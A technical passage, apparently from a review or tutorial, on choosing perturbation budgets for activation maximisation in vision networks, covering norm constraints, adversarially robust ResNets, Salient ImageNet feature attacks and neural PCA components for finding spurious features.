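Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, followed Erhan and colleagues in fixing the norm of the whole image. They trained a large network on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. One of its neurons distinguished faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, against 64.8% for always guessing "no face". To visualise this neuron, they maximised its output over images with ‖x‖₂ = 1, and the result was recognisably a face.

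Their method was already projected gradient descent, with a line search to set the step size. A line search tries different step lengths along the current direction and keeps one that improves the objective enough. This requires extra evaluations of the network at every step, whereas APGD can change its step size only at the checkpoints.

If 0 means black, a cap on ‖x‖₂ limits an image's distance from black rather than from gray. A plain gray image of 224 by 224 pixels has a norm of 194. So does an image with a quarter of its values at 1 and the rest at 0, yet that image is as far from gray as any image can be. A cap loose enough to admit plain gray therefore also admits images whose values are all 0 or 1. Every gray pixel also adds to the norm, so the search can make room for changes elsewhere by darkening areas that do not affect the neuron. Under a budget around gray, a gray background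 uses none of the budget.

The two constraints are equivalent if pixel values are shifted so that gray is 0, the search starts from gray, and both constraints set an upper limit. An exact norm constraint, such as the one Le and colleagues used, differs slightly because it forces the search to use the whole budget.

### A penalty in place of a cap

Another approach subtracts a cost for distance from the objective and imposes no limit. The search then maximises

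a(x₀ + δ) − λ‖δ‖₂²,

where λ sets the price. *SALVE* has a term of this type, alongside one that favours smoothness, but it penalises the norm of the whole image. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* used weight decay, which in its plain form also acts as an L2 penalty on the image, and found the pictures broadly stable as its strength varied from 0.00001 to 0.01.

For a neuron that is a weighted sum, the best change under the penalty is δ = w/(2λ), at a distance of ‖w‖/(2λ). With λ = 1/60 and ‖w‖ = 1, the distance and the rise in activation are both 30, the same as under a hard cap of 30. If the neuron's weights double, the rise under the hard cap doubles to 60 because the distance stays at 30. Under the penalty the distance also doubles, so the rise is 120. A fixed λ therefore allows the largest changes for the neurons that respond most strongly to them, which makes it harder to prevent over-activation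 across thousands of neurons.

The two forms are still closely related. Suppose the penalised search finds its true optimum, at distance r from the start image. Any image within r that activated the neuron more would have scored higher, because its penalty would be no larger. The penalised optimum is therefore also the best image under a hard cap of r, although the researcher learns r only after the search has finished. The reverse does not always hold, because a hard cap can be set at any distance, while some distances may be unreachable with any value of λ. If the neuron stays nearly silent up to some distance and then responds steeply, gradually lowering λ can make the optimum jump from the start image to a point well past the onset of the response.

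A penalty also doesn't guarantee that the finished image stays within the budget. Liang and colleagues raise the same problem with adversarial attacks that turn a constraint into a penalty, since the result may violate the original constraint. However, penalties are simpler to program and easy to combine with other terms, as in *SALVE*.

### How the norm shapes the picture

A four-pixel example shows how the norm affects the best change. The neuron is a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and the budget for each norm is set so that the best change has an L2 length of 0.4.

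| Budget | Best change from gray | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| L1, ε = 0.4 | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.32 |
| L2, ε = 0.4 | (0.32, 0.16, 0.16, 0.08) | 0.40 |
| L∞, ε = 0.2 | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.36 |

Under an L2 budget, the result is a scaled copy of the weights, so the change is concentrated in a few pixels only if the neuron depends on a few pixels. Under an L∞ budget, every pixel with a non-zero weight moves by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so a pixel that hardly affects the neuron changes as much as one that dominates it. As in a fully saturated image, the relative sizes of the weights are lost, but the contrast is low. For L∞ budgets, Mądry and colleagues replaced the normalised gradient in each step with its signs, so that every value moves by the same amount.

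For a 224 by 224 image, an L∞ budget of 0.077 allows an L2 distance of up to 30, reached only when all 150,528 values change by the full amount. An L2 budget of 30 permits all of those images and many others, including ones with a small region of strong contrast. The L2 budget suits feature visualisation better if the neuron detects a compact object, because the search can give the object strong contrast and leave the background gray, although it can also exaggerate the object.

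Projected gradient ascent can limit both the total change and the largest single change. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) does this for adversarial attacks, with an L1 budget and a separate cap c on each value. Its projection finds the nearest image that satisfies both constraints and the pixel range together, which avoids the losses from applying them in turn. At c = 1 the cap has no effect, since no pixel can move farther than that, and lowering c forces the search to spread its changes out. The same approach would work with an L2 budget. The projection would divide every entry of δ by a common factor, clip each to its own limits, and adjust the factor until the length of the result is ε.

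When Liang and colleagues compared attacks, they found that the share of pixels with substantial changes varied with the objective and the solver as well as the norm. Two visualisations made under the same norm and ε can therefore differ in how concentrated they look.

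## Why a bounded search needs an adversarially trained network

The perturbation budget limits the size of the change to the image but not its direction. In an ordinary classifier, the change that raises a neuron's output fastest is usually a fine-grained pattern that means nothing to a person, and lowering the budget only makes that pattern fainter.

Suppose a neuron has the weights u + 10v, where u and v are perpendicular patterns of length 1. Pattern u looks like part of an object, while v is a fine texture spread across all 150,528 values of the image. The photographs that activate the neuron typically lie 20 units from gray along u and 0.5 along v, so they raise the output by 25, of which v contributes 5. Pattern v is invisible in these photographs because half a unit of it changes each value by about a third of a brightness level on a 256-level scale.

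The search divides its budget in proportion to the weights, so the change contains ten times as much of v as of u, whatever the budget.

| Weights (illustrative) | ε | Change along u | Change along v | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u + 10v | 30 | 3.0 | 29.9 | 301 |
| u + 10v | 3 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 30 |
| u alone | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

A neuron that responds to both patterns reaches the photographs' level of 25 at a budget of 2.5. The image then differs from gray by less than two brightness levels per value and looks blank. At a budget of 30, the texture v is visible but obscures the object part u, so no budget gives a readable image. If the neuron does not respond to v, the whole budget goes into u.

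McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, found a similar weakness in networks that predict brain activity. They took 14 standard image networks and several robust ones, and fitted weighted sums of each network's features to brain scans of people looking at photographs. In one standard model of the fusiform face area, a barely visible change to a picture of a face pushed the predicted response well outside its expected range. Shuffled noise of the same size had little or no effect, so the response depended on the direction of the change and not just its size.

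### How adversarial training removes the hidden pattern

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to minimise the average loss L, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is, over labelled images (x, y). Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst nearby version of each image instead. Its objective is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(θ; x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over the training images and ρ is the training radius. The inner maximisation usually runs the projected gradient search described earlier, with the loss in place of a neuron's output. Each training step then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.

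If the neuron's output in the example is the score for the correct class, a change of length 3 can lower that score by about 30, more than the 25 that a typical photograph contributes. If the weight on v falls to zero, the photograph contributes 20 and a change of the same length can lower the score by only 3. Ordinary training keeps the weight on v because it adds 5 to the score on unaltered photographs, while adversarial training removes it because an attack can exploit it. This also suggests why robust networks are less accurate on ordinary photographs, since removing the weight on v discards real information about the class, even though v is invisible.

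Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, explain how such patterns could get into a network. They assume that each image is a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Every step of ordinary training moves a neuron's weights towards whatever correlates with the labels on average, so the neuron learns one pattern strongly and picks up a trace of all the others. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) puts this result in an equation, which reads, without its constants,

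w = M₁ + (k/d)(M₂ + M₃ + … + M_d).

Here M₁ is the neuron's own pattern, d is the number of patterns in the dictionary, and k is roughly how many of them a typical image contains. Allen-Zhu and Li call the second part a dense mixture.

For example, with d = 10,000 and k = 50, each trace has a weight of 0.005. A photograph contains few of the other patterns, and their positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, so the mixture adds only about 0.005 to the output. A change of the same length in the direction of the mixture adds 0.5. The effect can grow in later layers. Suppose a later neuron sums 100 of these neurons, all active, which have different patterns but nearly the same mixture. The patterns point in different directions, so their sum has a length of only 10. The sum of the mixtures has a length of about 50, so the steepest direction for the later neuron lies mostly along the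 mixture.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, for two-layer ReLU networks and data of this kind, adversarial training removes the mixtures and leaves most of each feature intact. They also found evidence of this in two deeper networks, AlexNet and ResNet-34, trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs. The proof does not cover a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and they present dense mixtures as only one of the causes of adversarial examples.

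### The same search on a standard and a robust network

Engstrom and colleagues first made the case for visualising robust networks. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one they had trained adversarially at an L2 radius of 3. On each network they maximised single penultimate-layer outputs, starting from noise and from randomly chosen photographs, with no extra terms to make the images smoother or more natural.

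In the robust network, the search produced recognisable patterns, and it produced the same pattern for a given neuron from different starting images. That pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the neuron most. Searches from plain gray gave recognisable patterns too, although Engstrom and colleagues show these only for the robust network. In the standard network, the search raised the neuron's output easily, but the images looked meaningless or contained abstract patterns that were hard to make out.

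The perturbation budget of 1,000 was too large to restrict the search, so the robust network's images were readable without any effective cap. In this comparison, adversarial training alone explains why the images showed a recognisable pattern instead of noise.

The evidence consists of pictures rather than viewers' ratings. The main examples come from networks that sorted images into nine broad groups, such as dogs and insects, though results on the full ImageNet were nearly identical. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) reached the same judgement in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. They illustrated the main text with robust networks because visualisations of standard ones are "often hard to parse", and put the standard versions in an appendix.

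Engstrom and colleagues also tried to improve the pictures from a standard network, VGG16, by randomly shifting and rotating the image during the search. The pictures improved but remained much harder to read than the robust network's. They object to such aids because a viewer cannot tell which parts of the picture come from the network and which from the aid. Adversarial training also builds in an assumption about human vision, that small changes should not matter, but it does so before the search begins. The picture can then show what the robust network responds to without such aids, although the assumption has changed the network itself.

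### How far the image has to move

In a second experiment, Engstrom and colleagues measured how much an image had to change before its representation changed substantially. They searched for a change to one photograph that would make all its penultimate-layer outputs match those of another. They limited the search to an L2 ball around the first photograph, repeated it at different radii, and recorded how much of the mismatch remained.

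The search came close to the target outputs with the standard network while the image stayed near the starting image, but with the robust network it came close only when the radius was far larger than the training radius of 3. Even at small radii, where the match was poor, the robust network's images showed recognisable features of the target photograph.

The same ε therefore has different effects in the two networks. In a standard network, an image can stay close to gray and still produce an extreme output, so the budget mainly sets the strength of the noise. In a robust network, a large change in the outputs requires a large change in the image, much of it visible, so the budget controls how much recognisable content the search can add.

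The training radius is also a poor upper limit for the budget. Engstrom and colleagues trained their network at a radius of 3, but its outputs still depended on visible content well beyond that distance, so the experiment gives no reason to reject a budget of 30 just because it is ten times the training radius. A small budget does not necessarily leave the image empty either. However, matching all 2,048 penultimate outputs is much more demanding than raising one of them, and the searches started from photographs instead of gray. We therefore cannot use the radii in this experiment to determine where a single neuron's visualisation becomes readable or where over-activation begins.

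### The loss of accuracy

The robust networks in this study were less accurate on unaltered images. On ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 classified 57.90% of test images correctly, against 76.13% for the standard one. Under attack within an L2 radius of 3, the robust network classified 35.16% correctly and the standard network 0.13%. The drop was smaller on the nine-group task, where accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.01% to 92.39%. Wong and colleagues reported a smaller gap on ImageNet, with 61.23% for their robust ResNet-50 and 74.03% for the standard one.

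Robust ImageNet networks have since become much more accurate. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 of them with ordinary networks of the same design. The robust networks averaged 73.12% accuracy, 8.52 percentage points below their counterparts. Individual differences ranged from 20.51 points below to 0.39 above. The ten most robust networks averaged 77.94%, higher than the standard ResNet-50 in Engstrom and colleagues' study, though part of the improvement comes from newer and often larger designs.

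*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of four leading robust networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The best, Swin-L, reached 79.7% on unaltered photographs and 62.3% under attack. A robust ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, reached 71.0% and 42.2%.

These newer networks were trained against L∞ changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, not L2 changes of length 3. An L∞ change of that size can have an L2 length of up to 6.1 in a 224 by 224 image, but it cannot be concentrated in a few pixels. The accuracy figures are therefore not directly comparable, and they do not show whether the newer networks give visualisations as readable as those from an L2-trained ResNet-50.

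### Whether the pictures explain the right network

People usually want to understand a network they already use, and most such networks are not robust. A robust network and its standard counterpart differ in accuracy, so they compute different things. A picture of a robust neuron may therefore do little to explain why a standard classifier mistakes a bird feeder for a hummingbird. Wong and colleagues suggest that standard networks are hard to visualise possibly because they rely on features people cannot understand. If so, the unreadable picture is accurate, and switching to a robust network hides part of how the standard one works.

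Researchers usually respond by treating the robust network's picture as a hypothesis about other networks. If a robust neuron appears to respond to bird feeders, they can collect photographs of feeders without birds and see how often standard classifiers label them "hummingbird". They don't have to visualise the standard classifier, and the photographs contain no artefacts from a search. This test can show that a standard classifier shares a feature with the robust network, but it cannot reveal features that only the standard classifier uses.

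There is some reason to expect ordinary and adversarially trained networks to share features. Allen-Zhu and Li compared each neuron's weights before and after adversarial training, scoring their similarity from 0 to 1. They propose that the similarity is high for most neurons, for example above 0.8, while both sets of weights have little in common with the random values ordinary training started from. However, they started adversarial training from an ordinary trained network, and a robust network trained from scratch could divide the same features among its neurons differently.

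McNeal and Ratan Murty tested the overlap by using one brain model to alter an image and testing the altered image on the others. Pilot tests suggested that people could not notice changes within an L2 budget of 5. At that budget, changes made with standard networks had little effect on other networks. Changes made with robust networks transferred somewhat better but were too weak to alter the predictions much. They then increased the budget until each change had about the same effect on the network that produced it.

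The robust networks needed much larger changes, but these transferred reliably, especially to other robust networks. Viewers could also make sense of them. Changes aimed at the face area made an image look more or less like a face, and changes meant to excite a scene area turned people into parts of the background. Random noise of the same size transferred less well, so size alone does not explain the transfer. But noise is a weak control, since changes from standard networks might also transfer better if they were larger.

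These tests compared models with one another, without new brain recordings. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded from face-selective areas of the visual cortex in two macaques. They found that a standard and a robust ResNet-50 predicted the responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. They then used each network to alter ten photographs in graded steps intended to raise or lower a recording site's activity. At five sites in the first monkey, the average correlation between the intended and recorded levels was 0.855 for images made with the robust network and 0.470 for those made with the standard one. In the second monkey, the figures were 0.711 and 0.308.

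This is good evidence that changes made with a robust network can affect a visual system that never went through adversarial training, though the sample was small and a monkey's cortex is not a standard classifier. A later conference abstract by some of the same researchers, *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026), likewise reports that a model can predict neurons' responses well and still fail to control them.

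Over-activation can also transfer from a network to real neurons. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used a robust network to alter photographs and recorded the effect on macaque neurons. At two of three example sites, the average responses to the altered photographs were 514 and 252 spikes per second, above the highest responses to the originals, which were 294 and 223. The third site stayed within its natural range. The changes were nearly imperceptible, so even with a robust network, a strong response does not always require an obvious change to the image. The network generally predicted larger effects than were recorded, which suggests that some of the over-activation in a model is specific to the model.

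Robust networks can also disagree sharply with people about what an image shows. Reznik and colleagues searched for images that one robust network would assign to one class and a second network to another. They searched the inputs of an image generator because earlier pixel searches on smaller images had often produced pictures that people could not recognise, even when both networks were robust. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each network matched individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about chance, while the majority choice of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

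Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a network only within a small distance of natural images. A plain gray starting image lies far outside that region. When Reznik and colleagues tested each network on images designed to make two other networks disagree, its agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%, so the mismatch was worst for the networks that the search had targeted. Activation maximisation also targets the network that its pictures are meant to explain.

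## The budgets used in published work on robust networks

Published budgets for visualising robust networks range from 30 to 1,000 in L2 distance, but the larger ones probably had no effect on the pictures. The table lists three of these budgets alongside the other limits on a search, its length and the pixel range.

| | Engstrom and colleagues | Singla and Feizi | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
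| Quantity maximised | One neuron | One neuron | One neural PCA component |
| Start image | Photograph, noise or gray | Photograph | Gray |
| Budget ε | 1,000 | 500 | 30 |
| Steps × step size | 200 × 1 = 200 | 25 × 40 = 1,000 | 200 steps, size set by APGD |
| Pixel limit | 194 from gray, up to 388 otherwise | 194 to 388 | 194 |
| Greatest possible distance | 194 from gray, at most 200 otherwise | 194 to 388 | 30 |
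| Limit that applies | Pixel range or length of the search | Pixel range | Budget |

The distances assume normalised steps, values clipped to between 0 and 1, and images of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for a ResNet-50, which all three groups used. The image size matters least of these assumptions, because two images must be more than 288 pixels a side to be 500 apart, and more than 577 to be 1,000 apart.

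Clipping matters more for the budget of 500. Without it, the search could reach the cap, but the typical change would then be 1.29 per value, more than the whole range from black to white. The resulting image would still have to be clipped before it could be displayed.

A cap of 1,000 seems meant to switch the budget off, since 200 normalised steps of size 1 can move the image a distance of at most 200. Engstrom and colleagues used a much smaller cap when they wanted it to take effect. During adversarial training, they searched for the worst nearby image within a radius of 3, using 7 steps of 0.5, which is just enough to reach the edge.

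They limited the change only when they wanted to add a feature such as stripes to a photograph without losing its content. They stopped the search as soon as the chosen neuron's output exceeded that of every other neuron in the layer. This rule adapts to each photograph, but it doesn't ensure that the neuron stays within its natural range, because the neuron may pass its natural maximum before it overtakes the others.

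The least certain assumption is that the steps were normalised. Engstrom and colleagues mention normalised steps only for adversarial training, and Singla and Feizi list a step size, a number of steps and a cap without mentioning normalisation. If Singla and Feizi's steps were normalised, a single step could move the image by 40, farther than Neuhaus and colleagues allowed in a whole search. Otherwise, the total distance was at most 1,000 times the average length of the gradient. If that average was 0.03, the image would have moved no more than 30, which in practice is the same limit that Neuhaus and colleagues used.

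The pictures suggest that Singla and Feizi's searches stopped well short of the pixel limit. Neuhaus and colleagues remark that a feature attack looks much like the photograph it started from, whereas an image at the pixel limit would have every value at 0 or 1 and keep little of the photograph. The actual distance was therefore probably much less than 388, but finding it would require measuring the finished images.

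The budget of 30 restricts the search to about 15% of the distance from gray to the farthest image. If the search spreads the change evenly, each value can change by about 20 of 255 brightness levels. If it concentrates the change, it can produce a clearly visible object on a gray background, but not a full scene with the contrast of an ordinary photograph.

### Feature attacks in Salient ImageNet

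The name "feature attack" comes from *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), in which Singla, Nushi and colleagues looked for visual features whose presence or absence is associated with a classifier's mistakes. They used a robust ResNet-50 to extract the features, even when diagnosing an ordinary classifier. To find out what a neuron responded to, they collected the six photographs that activated it most, made a heat map for each, and altered each photograph to raise the neuron's output.

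Singla and colleagues used the altered photographs to resolve cases where the heat maps were ambiguous, as in the later example of the cougar and the wires. For one neuron, the heat maps highlighted a monkey's body, tail or face in different photographs, while the feature attacks amplified its limbs and tail.

Singla and Feizi used the same kind of display to build Salient ImageNet, a collection of ImageNet photographs with masks over the regions that activate particular neurons. They wanted to separate core features, which are part of the object, from spurious ones. Since a ResNet-50 has too many penultimate neurons to inspect for every class, they ranked the neurons for each class by

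importance = (average output) × (weight for the class),

taking the average over the training photographs that the robust network assigned to the class. A neuron with an average output of 0.5 and a weight of 2 has an importance of 1.0, for example, and ranks above one with an average output of 3 and a weight of 0.2. Singla and Feizi kept the top five neurons for each of 232 classes, which gave 1,160 pairs of a class and a neuron.

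Five crowd workers judged each pair. They saw the five photographs within the class that most activated the neuron, along with the heat maps and feature attacks made from those photographs. They decided whether the neuron focused on the main object, a separate object or the background. The feature counted as spurious if most of them chose a separate object or the background, which happened for 160 pairs across 93 classes.

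The feature attacks probably had little influence on these decisions, so even badly exaggerated attacks are unlikely to have changed many labels. Under the instructions, workers could ignore the attacks unless a heat map covered more than one object. When workers explained their answers, they used the word "highlighted", the study's term for the heat maps, more than 1,200 times and "amplified", its term for the attacks, only 29 times. This count overstates the contrast, because the question was about the "highlighted" region.

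In later tests, which also did not depend on the attacks, Singla and Feizi added noise to the regions that the heat maps marked and measured how much accuracy an ordinary ResNet-50 lost. For the class "drake" (a male duck), noise over spurious regions such as the water lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise over core regions such as the head lowered it by at most 4.6.

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the labelling to the remaining 768 classes and kept the same settings for the feature attack. With the earlier labels, this gave 630 spurious features in 357 classes, out of 5,000 pairs. (Neuhaus and colleagues quote these totals but credit them to the original Salient ImageNet paper.) A second group of workers checked whether each neuron's heat maps marked the same thing across many photographs. They confirmed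 this for 96.5% of the core features and 86.8% of the spurious ones, so the masks for spurious features are somewhat less reliable.

The later paper *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) uses the same 630 features to sort photographs instead of altering them. It scores each photograph by how strongly the photograph activates the neurons labelled spurious for its class, measured in standard deviations from the class average. Otters in water, for example, score higher than otters on land. All 89 classifiers tested were less accurate on the low-scoring photographs. The feature attacks helped people label the neurons, but the scores come entirely from natural activations, so over-activation cannot distort them directly.

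### What a neural PCA component measures

Several of a class's top five neurons may respond to the same thing, which wastes inspection effort and leaves less room for other features among the five. Neuhaus and colleagues found that three of the top five neurons for "badger" in Singla and Feizi's network had the same five most activating photographs. For "groom", four neurons responded to very similar photographs, yet the crowd workers had labelled three of those neurons spurious and one core.

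Neuhaus and colleagues therefore looked for combinations of neurons that capture different kinds of photograph within a class. Let φ(x) be the list of penultimate outputs for an image x, and let w be the list of weights for the chosen class. They multiply the two lists entry by entry:

ψ(x) = w ⊙ φ(x).

Each entry of ψ(x) is one neuron's contribution to the class score. The entries add up to the score, apart from a constant.

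The next step is principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions in which a set of data varies most. Neuhaus and colleagues compute ψ(x) for every training photograph of the class and subtract the average, ψ̄. PCA then gives a list of directions v₁, v₂ and so on. All have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the list runs from the direction with the most variation to the one with the least. The value of component l for an image is

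αₗ(x) = ⟨1, vₗ⟩ ⟨ψ(x) − ψ̄, vₗ⟩.

The angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries, and 1 is a list of ones, so ⟨1, vₗ⟩ is the sum of the entries of vₗ. The right-hand factor measures how far the image lies from the class average along vₗ. Multiplying by ⟨1, vₗ⟩ converts this distance into points of class score. The values of all the components add up to the class score, apart from a constant.

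Suppose a class depends on only two neurons, and a photograph's contributions exceed the class average by 2 and 1. Let the directions be v₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and v₂ = (−0.6, 0.8).

| | Distance along the direction | Sum of the direction's entries | Value of the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.08 |
| v₂ | 2 × (−0.6) + 1 × 0.8 = −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.08 |

The values add up to 3, as do the neurons' own contributions. Almost all of the rise in the class score is now attributed to a single component, even though both neurons produced it.

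To visualise a component, Neuhaus and colleagues maximise αₗ within the budget around gray. The component is a weighted sum of penultimate outputs plus a constant, so this is activation maximisation applied to a combination of neurons. When some weights are negative, maximising αₗ means raising some neurons while keeping others low, whereas a feature attack maximises only its target neuron.

### From components to spurious features

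Each class has 2,048 components, too many for a person to inspect. Neuhaus and colleagues generated images for the 128 components with the most variation, or 128,000 images across ImageNet. For each class they kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to that class with the highest confidence. The search had maximised only the component, so high confidence was a sign that the feature could trigger the label by itself.

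The budget therefore affected more than how the images looked. A larger ε would let the search raise each component further, so some images that fell short of high confidence at ε = 30 might reach it. The ranking could also change, which would change the ten components that people inspected. Neuhaus and colleagues give no results for other budgets, so the size of this effect is unknown.

A machine learning researcher then examined each of the ten components, using the optimised image, the five training photographs with the highest value of the component, and heat maps for all six. The researcher marked a component as spurious if it met three conditions:

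1. The optimised image mainly showed something that did not belong to the class.
2. The five photographs consistently showed the same thing.
3. The heat maps were mostly off the class object.

Each class took about 45 seconds, and all of ImageNet took about 13 hours. The researcher marked 337 components. A second person checked them and removed any that seemed wrong, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

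For "hummingbird", one component's image showed a bird feeder and no bird. About 15% of the class's training photographs showed a feeder, and another 15% showed part of one. None of the top five hummingbird neurons in Singla and Feizi's network had revealed the feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues computed the top five neural PCA components for the same network and found that these gave more varied groups of photographs than the neurons had.

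Neuhaus and colleagues also tested the features on real photographs and other networks. They sorted the 9 million images in OpenImages, a public collection, by the value of a spurious component and looked for images that showed the feature without the class object. Three ordinary classifiers and the robust one all labelled pictures of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird", even when bees were sitting on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet label.

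The group also built a test set called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. For each feature, they calculated how often a classifier gives a higher class probability to a genuine photograph of the class than to one showing only the spurious feature. A perfect classifier would score 1. The robust ResNet-50 averaged 0.630, while an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the same 1,000 classes averaged 0.851. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the robust network because it was one of four classifiers used to select the photographs, and a photograph could enter the set only if at least two of the four got it wrong.

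Neuhaus and colleagues then removed the spurious components from the class score by subtracting each one's value whenever it was positive, without retraining the network. The robust network's average rose from 0.630 to 0.763, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Since they had used the components to choose the test photographs, they also collected 30 photographs of feeders, canal-side buildings and American flags without automatic filtering. The original network gave 21 of them the wrong label it had learned to associate with the feature (hummingbird, gondola or flagpole). After the correction, it did so for 7.

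These results are good evidence that the components correspond to features that classifiers rely on, and that images made with a budget of 30 can help people find them. They don't show that a budget of 100 or 500 would have worked less well. Much of the evidence also comes from the photographs and the component values, which don't depend on ε once someone has chosen a component.

The totals of 322 and 630 spurious features are a poor measure of which kind of picture is better, because the two studies counted differently. Neuhaus and colleagues inspected ten components per class and marked 322, about 3% of them. They counted only harmful features, meaning those strong enough to trigger the label without the object, and required both labellers to agree. The crowd workers for Salient ImageNet inspected five neurons per class and marked 630, or 12.6%. They judged mostly from heat maps and accepted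 any spurious feature by majority vote. The longer list also does not contain the shorter one, since Salient ImageNet reports no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet.

### Other explanations for the difference in the pictures

Neuhaus and colleagues attribute over-activation to feature attacks on individual neurons, citing Engstrom and colleagues, Singla and Feizi, and the earlier paper that named feature attacks. Not all of these attacks started from a gray image, so the comparison involves more than a change of budget.

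The choice of start image alone could cause over-activation. Singla and Feizi started from the five photographs in a class that activated the neuron most. The top photograph already gives the highest natural output for that class, so any step that increases the output exceeds the class's natural maximum, however small the budget, although photographs of another class may still activate the neuron more strongly. A search from gray usually has to pass through the natural range first. In the earlier example of a neuron that is a weighted sum, the best photograph raises the output 10 above its value for gray. Ignoring pixel limits, a search with a budget of 30 reaches 30 above that value if it starts from gray, but 40 above it if it starts from the photograph.

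Searching for an image that raises a component also spreads the effect over many neurons. Suppose, for simplicity, that the component depends equally on 25 neurons, all equally sensitive to the image, and that the best change for raising one neuron doesn't affect the others. The best change for the component then raises each neuron by only a fifth as much as a search aimed at that neuron alone, because 1/√25 = 0.2. In real networks, a change that raises one neuron can also affect others, so the reduction would be different, but each neuron could stay closer to its natural range without a smaller budget. The component could still go far beyond its own range.

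The optimisers also differ, which may have the opposite effect. APGD with 200 steps will probably find a higher activation within a given distance than 25 fixed steps, so this difference alone should make the neural PCA images more over-activated. But a fixed step of 40, if normalised, changes the image abruptly and may push many pixels to their limits before the search refines the pattern. This could make a feature attack look harsh even at a moderate activation.

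The networks also differ in the figure that Neuhaus and colleagues cite for their claim. The feature attacks come from Singla and Feizi's ResNet-50, which was robust to L2 changes, and the component images come from a ResNet-50 trained to be robust under several norms. Neuhaus and colleagues chose the second network because its developers had reported that it was especially good at generating recognisable images, so some of the difference in quality may come from the training. Elsewhere they compare neurons and components within a single network, but they measure which photographs activate each most, not how exaggerated the optimised images look.

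The gray-start images from Engstrom and colleagues are a somewhat closer comparison because they at least use the same start image. They were recognisable without an effective budget, so a readable picture from gray does not require a small budget, at least for the neurons shown. But Engstrom and colleagues do not give the ratio of the images' activations to the neurons' natural maxima, so the images could be both readable and heavily over-activated.

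The budget very likely explains part of the difference. With the same network, target and start image, every image allowed at ε = 30 is also allowed at ε = 500, so the highest attainable activation cannot fall as the budget grows. It might rise a lot or hardly at all, and the published comparison doesn't show which, because other things changed along with the budget.

Neuhaus and colleagues had some of the numbers needed to measure over-activation. Their labelling screen displayed each component's value for the optimised image next to its values for the top five photographs. Dividing the first value by the highest of the five would show how far the component exceeded its range on the training photographs of its class. They do not summarise these values or report the corresponding outputs for the feature attacks.

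## How to choose and test a budget

Neuhaus and colleagues give results for a single budget, so anyone with a different network, image size or start image has to choose their own. The choice depends on how strongly the resulting image activates the neuron compared with photographs, and on whether people can tell what it shows.

### Budgets that are too small or too large

If the search spreads a budget of 5 evenly over a 224 by 224 image, each value changes by about 3 of the 255 brightness levels, too little to see on a gray background.

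Faintness is partly a display problem, because a researcher can multiply the change δ by ten before showing it. If the neuron is a weighted sum and no pixel reaches its limit, the amplified picture is exactly what a budget ten times as large would have produced. In a deep network, the amplified picture can differ from the one the larger budget would produce, and the neuron's output on it may be very different from its output on the unamplified picture. A caption should therefore state the amplification.

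A budget can also be too small for the content to appear at all. The clearest examples come from visual counterfactuals, which are photographs altered to show what would make a classifier choose a different label. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) tried to turn a paddle into a bearskin, the tall fur hat. The budget was too small for this change under all three norms they tested, and none of the results was meaningful.

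A different problem arises when a neuron outputs zero on gray. Suppose its output is max(0, w·δ − 4), where ‖w‖ = 1. Every image within a distance of 4 from gray gives zero, so no budget up to 4 can activate the neuron. At ε = 30 the best image would give 26, but a search from plain gray won't find it at any ε, because the gradient there is zero. Adding a little random noise to the gray may not help either, since even noise of length 30 typically has a component of only about 0.08 along w, far below the 4 needed.

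It is more reliable to maximise w·δ − 4, the value before the ReLU, until it becomes positive, and then switch to the neuron's output. A penultimate neuron of a ResNet-50 outputs zero only if all 49 of the ReLU outputs it averages are zero, but this can easily happen on uniform gray, where most grid positions receive nearly the same input. The neural PCA components that Neuhaus and colleagues maximised are less prone to this problem, because each one combines many neurons and it is usually enough for a few of them to be active on gray.

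The danger of a large budget is over-activation and, when the search starts from a photograph, the loss of the photograph's content.

### Why one value cannot suit every neuron

Near gray, a neuron's output rises by about ‖∇a‖ for each unit of distance. The distance needed to reach a target output T is therefore roughly

(T − a(x₀)) / ‖∇a(x₀)‖.

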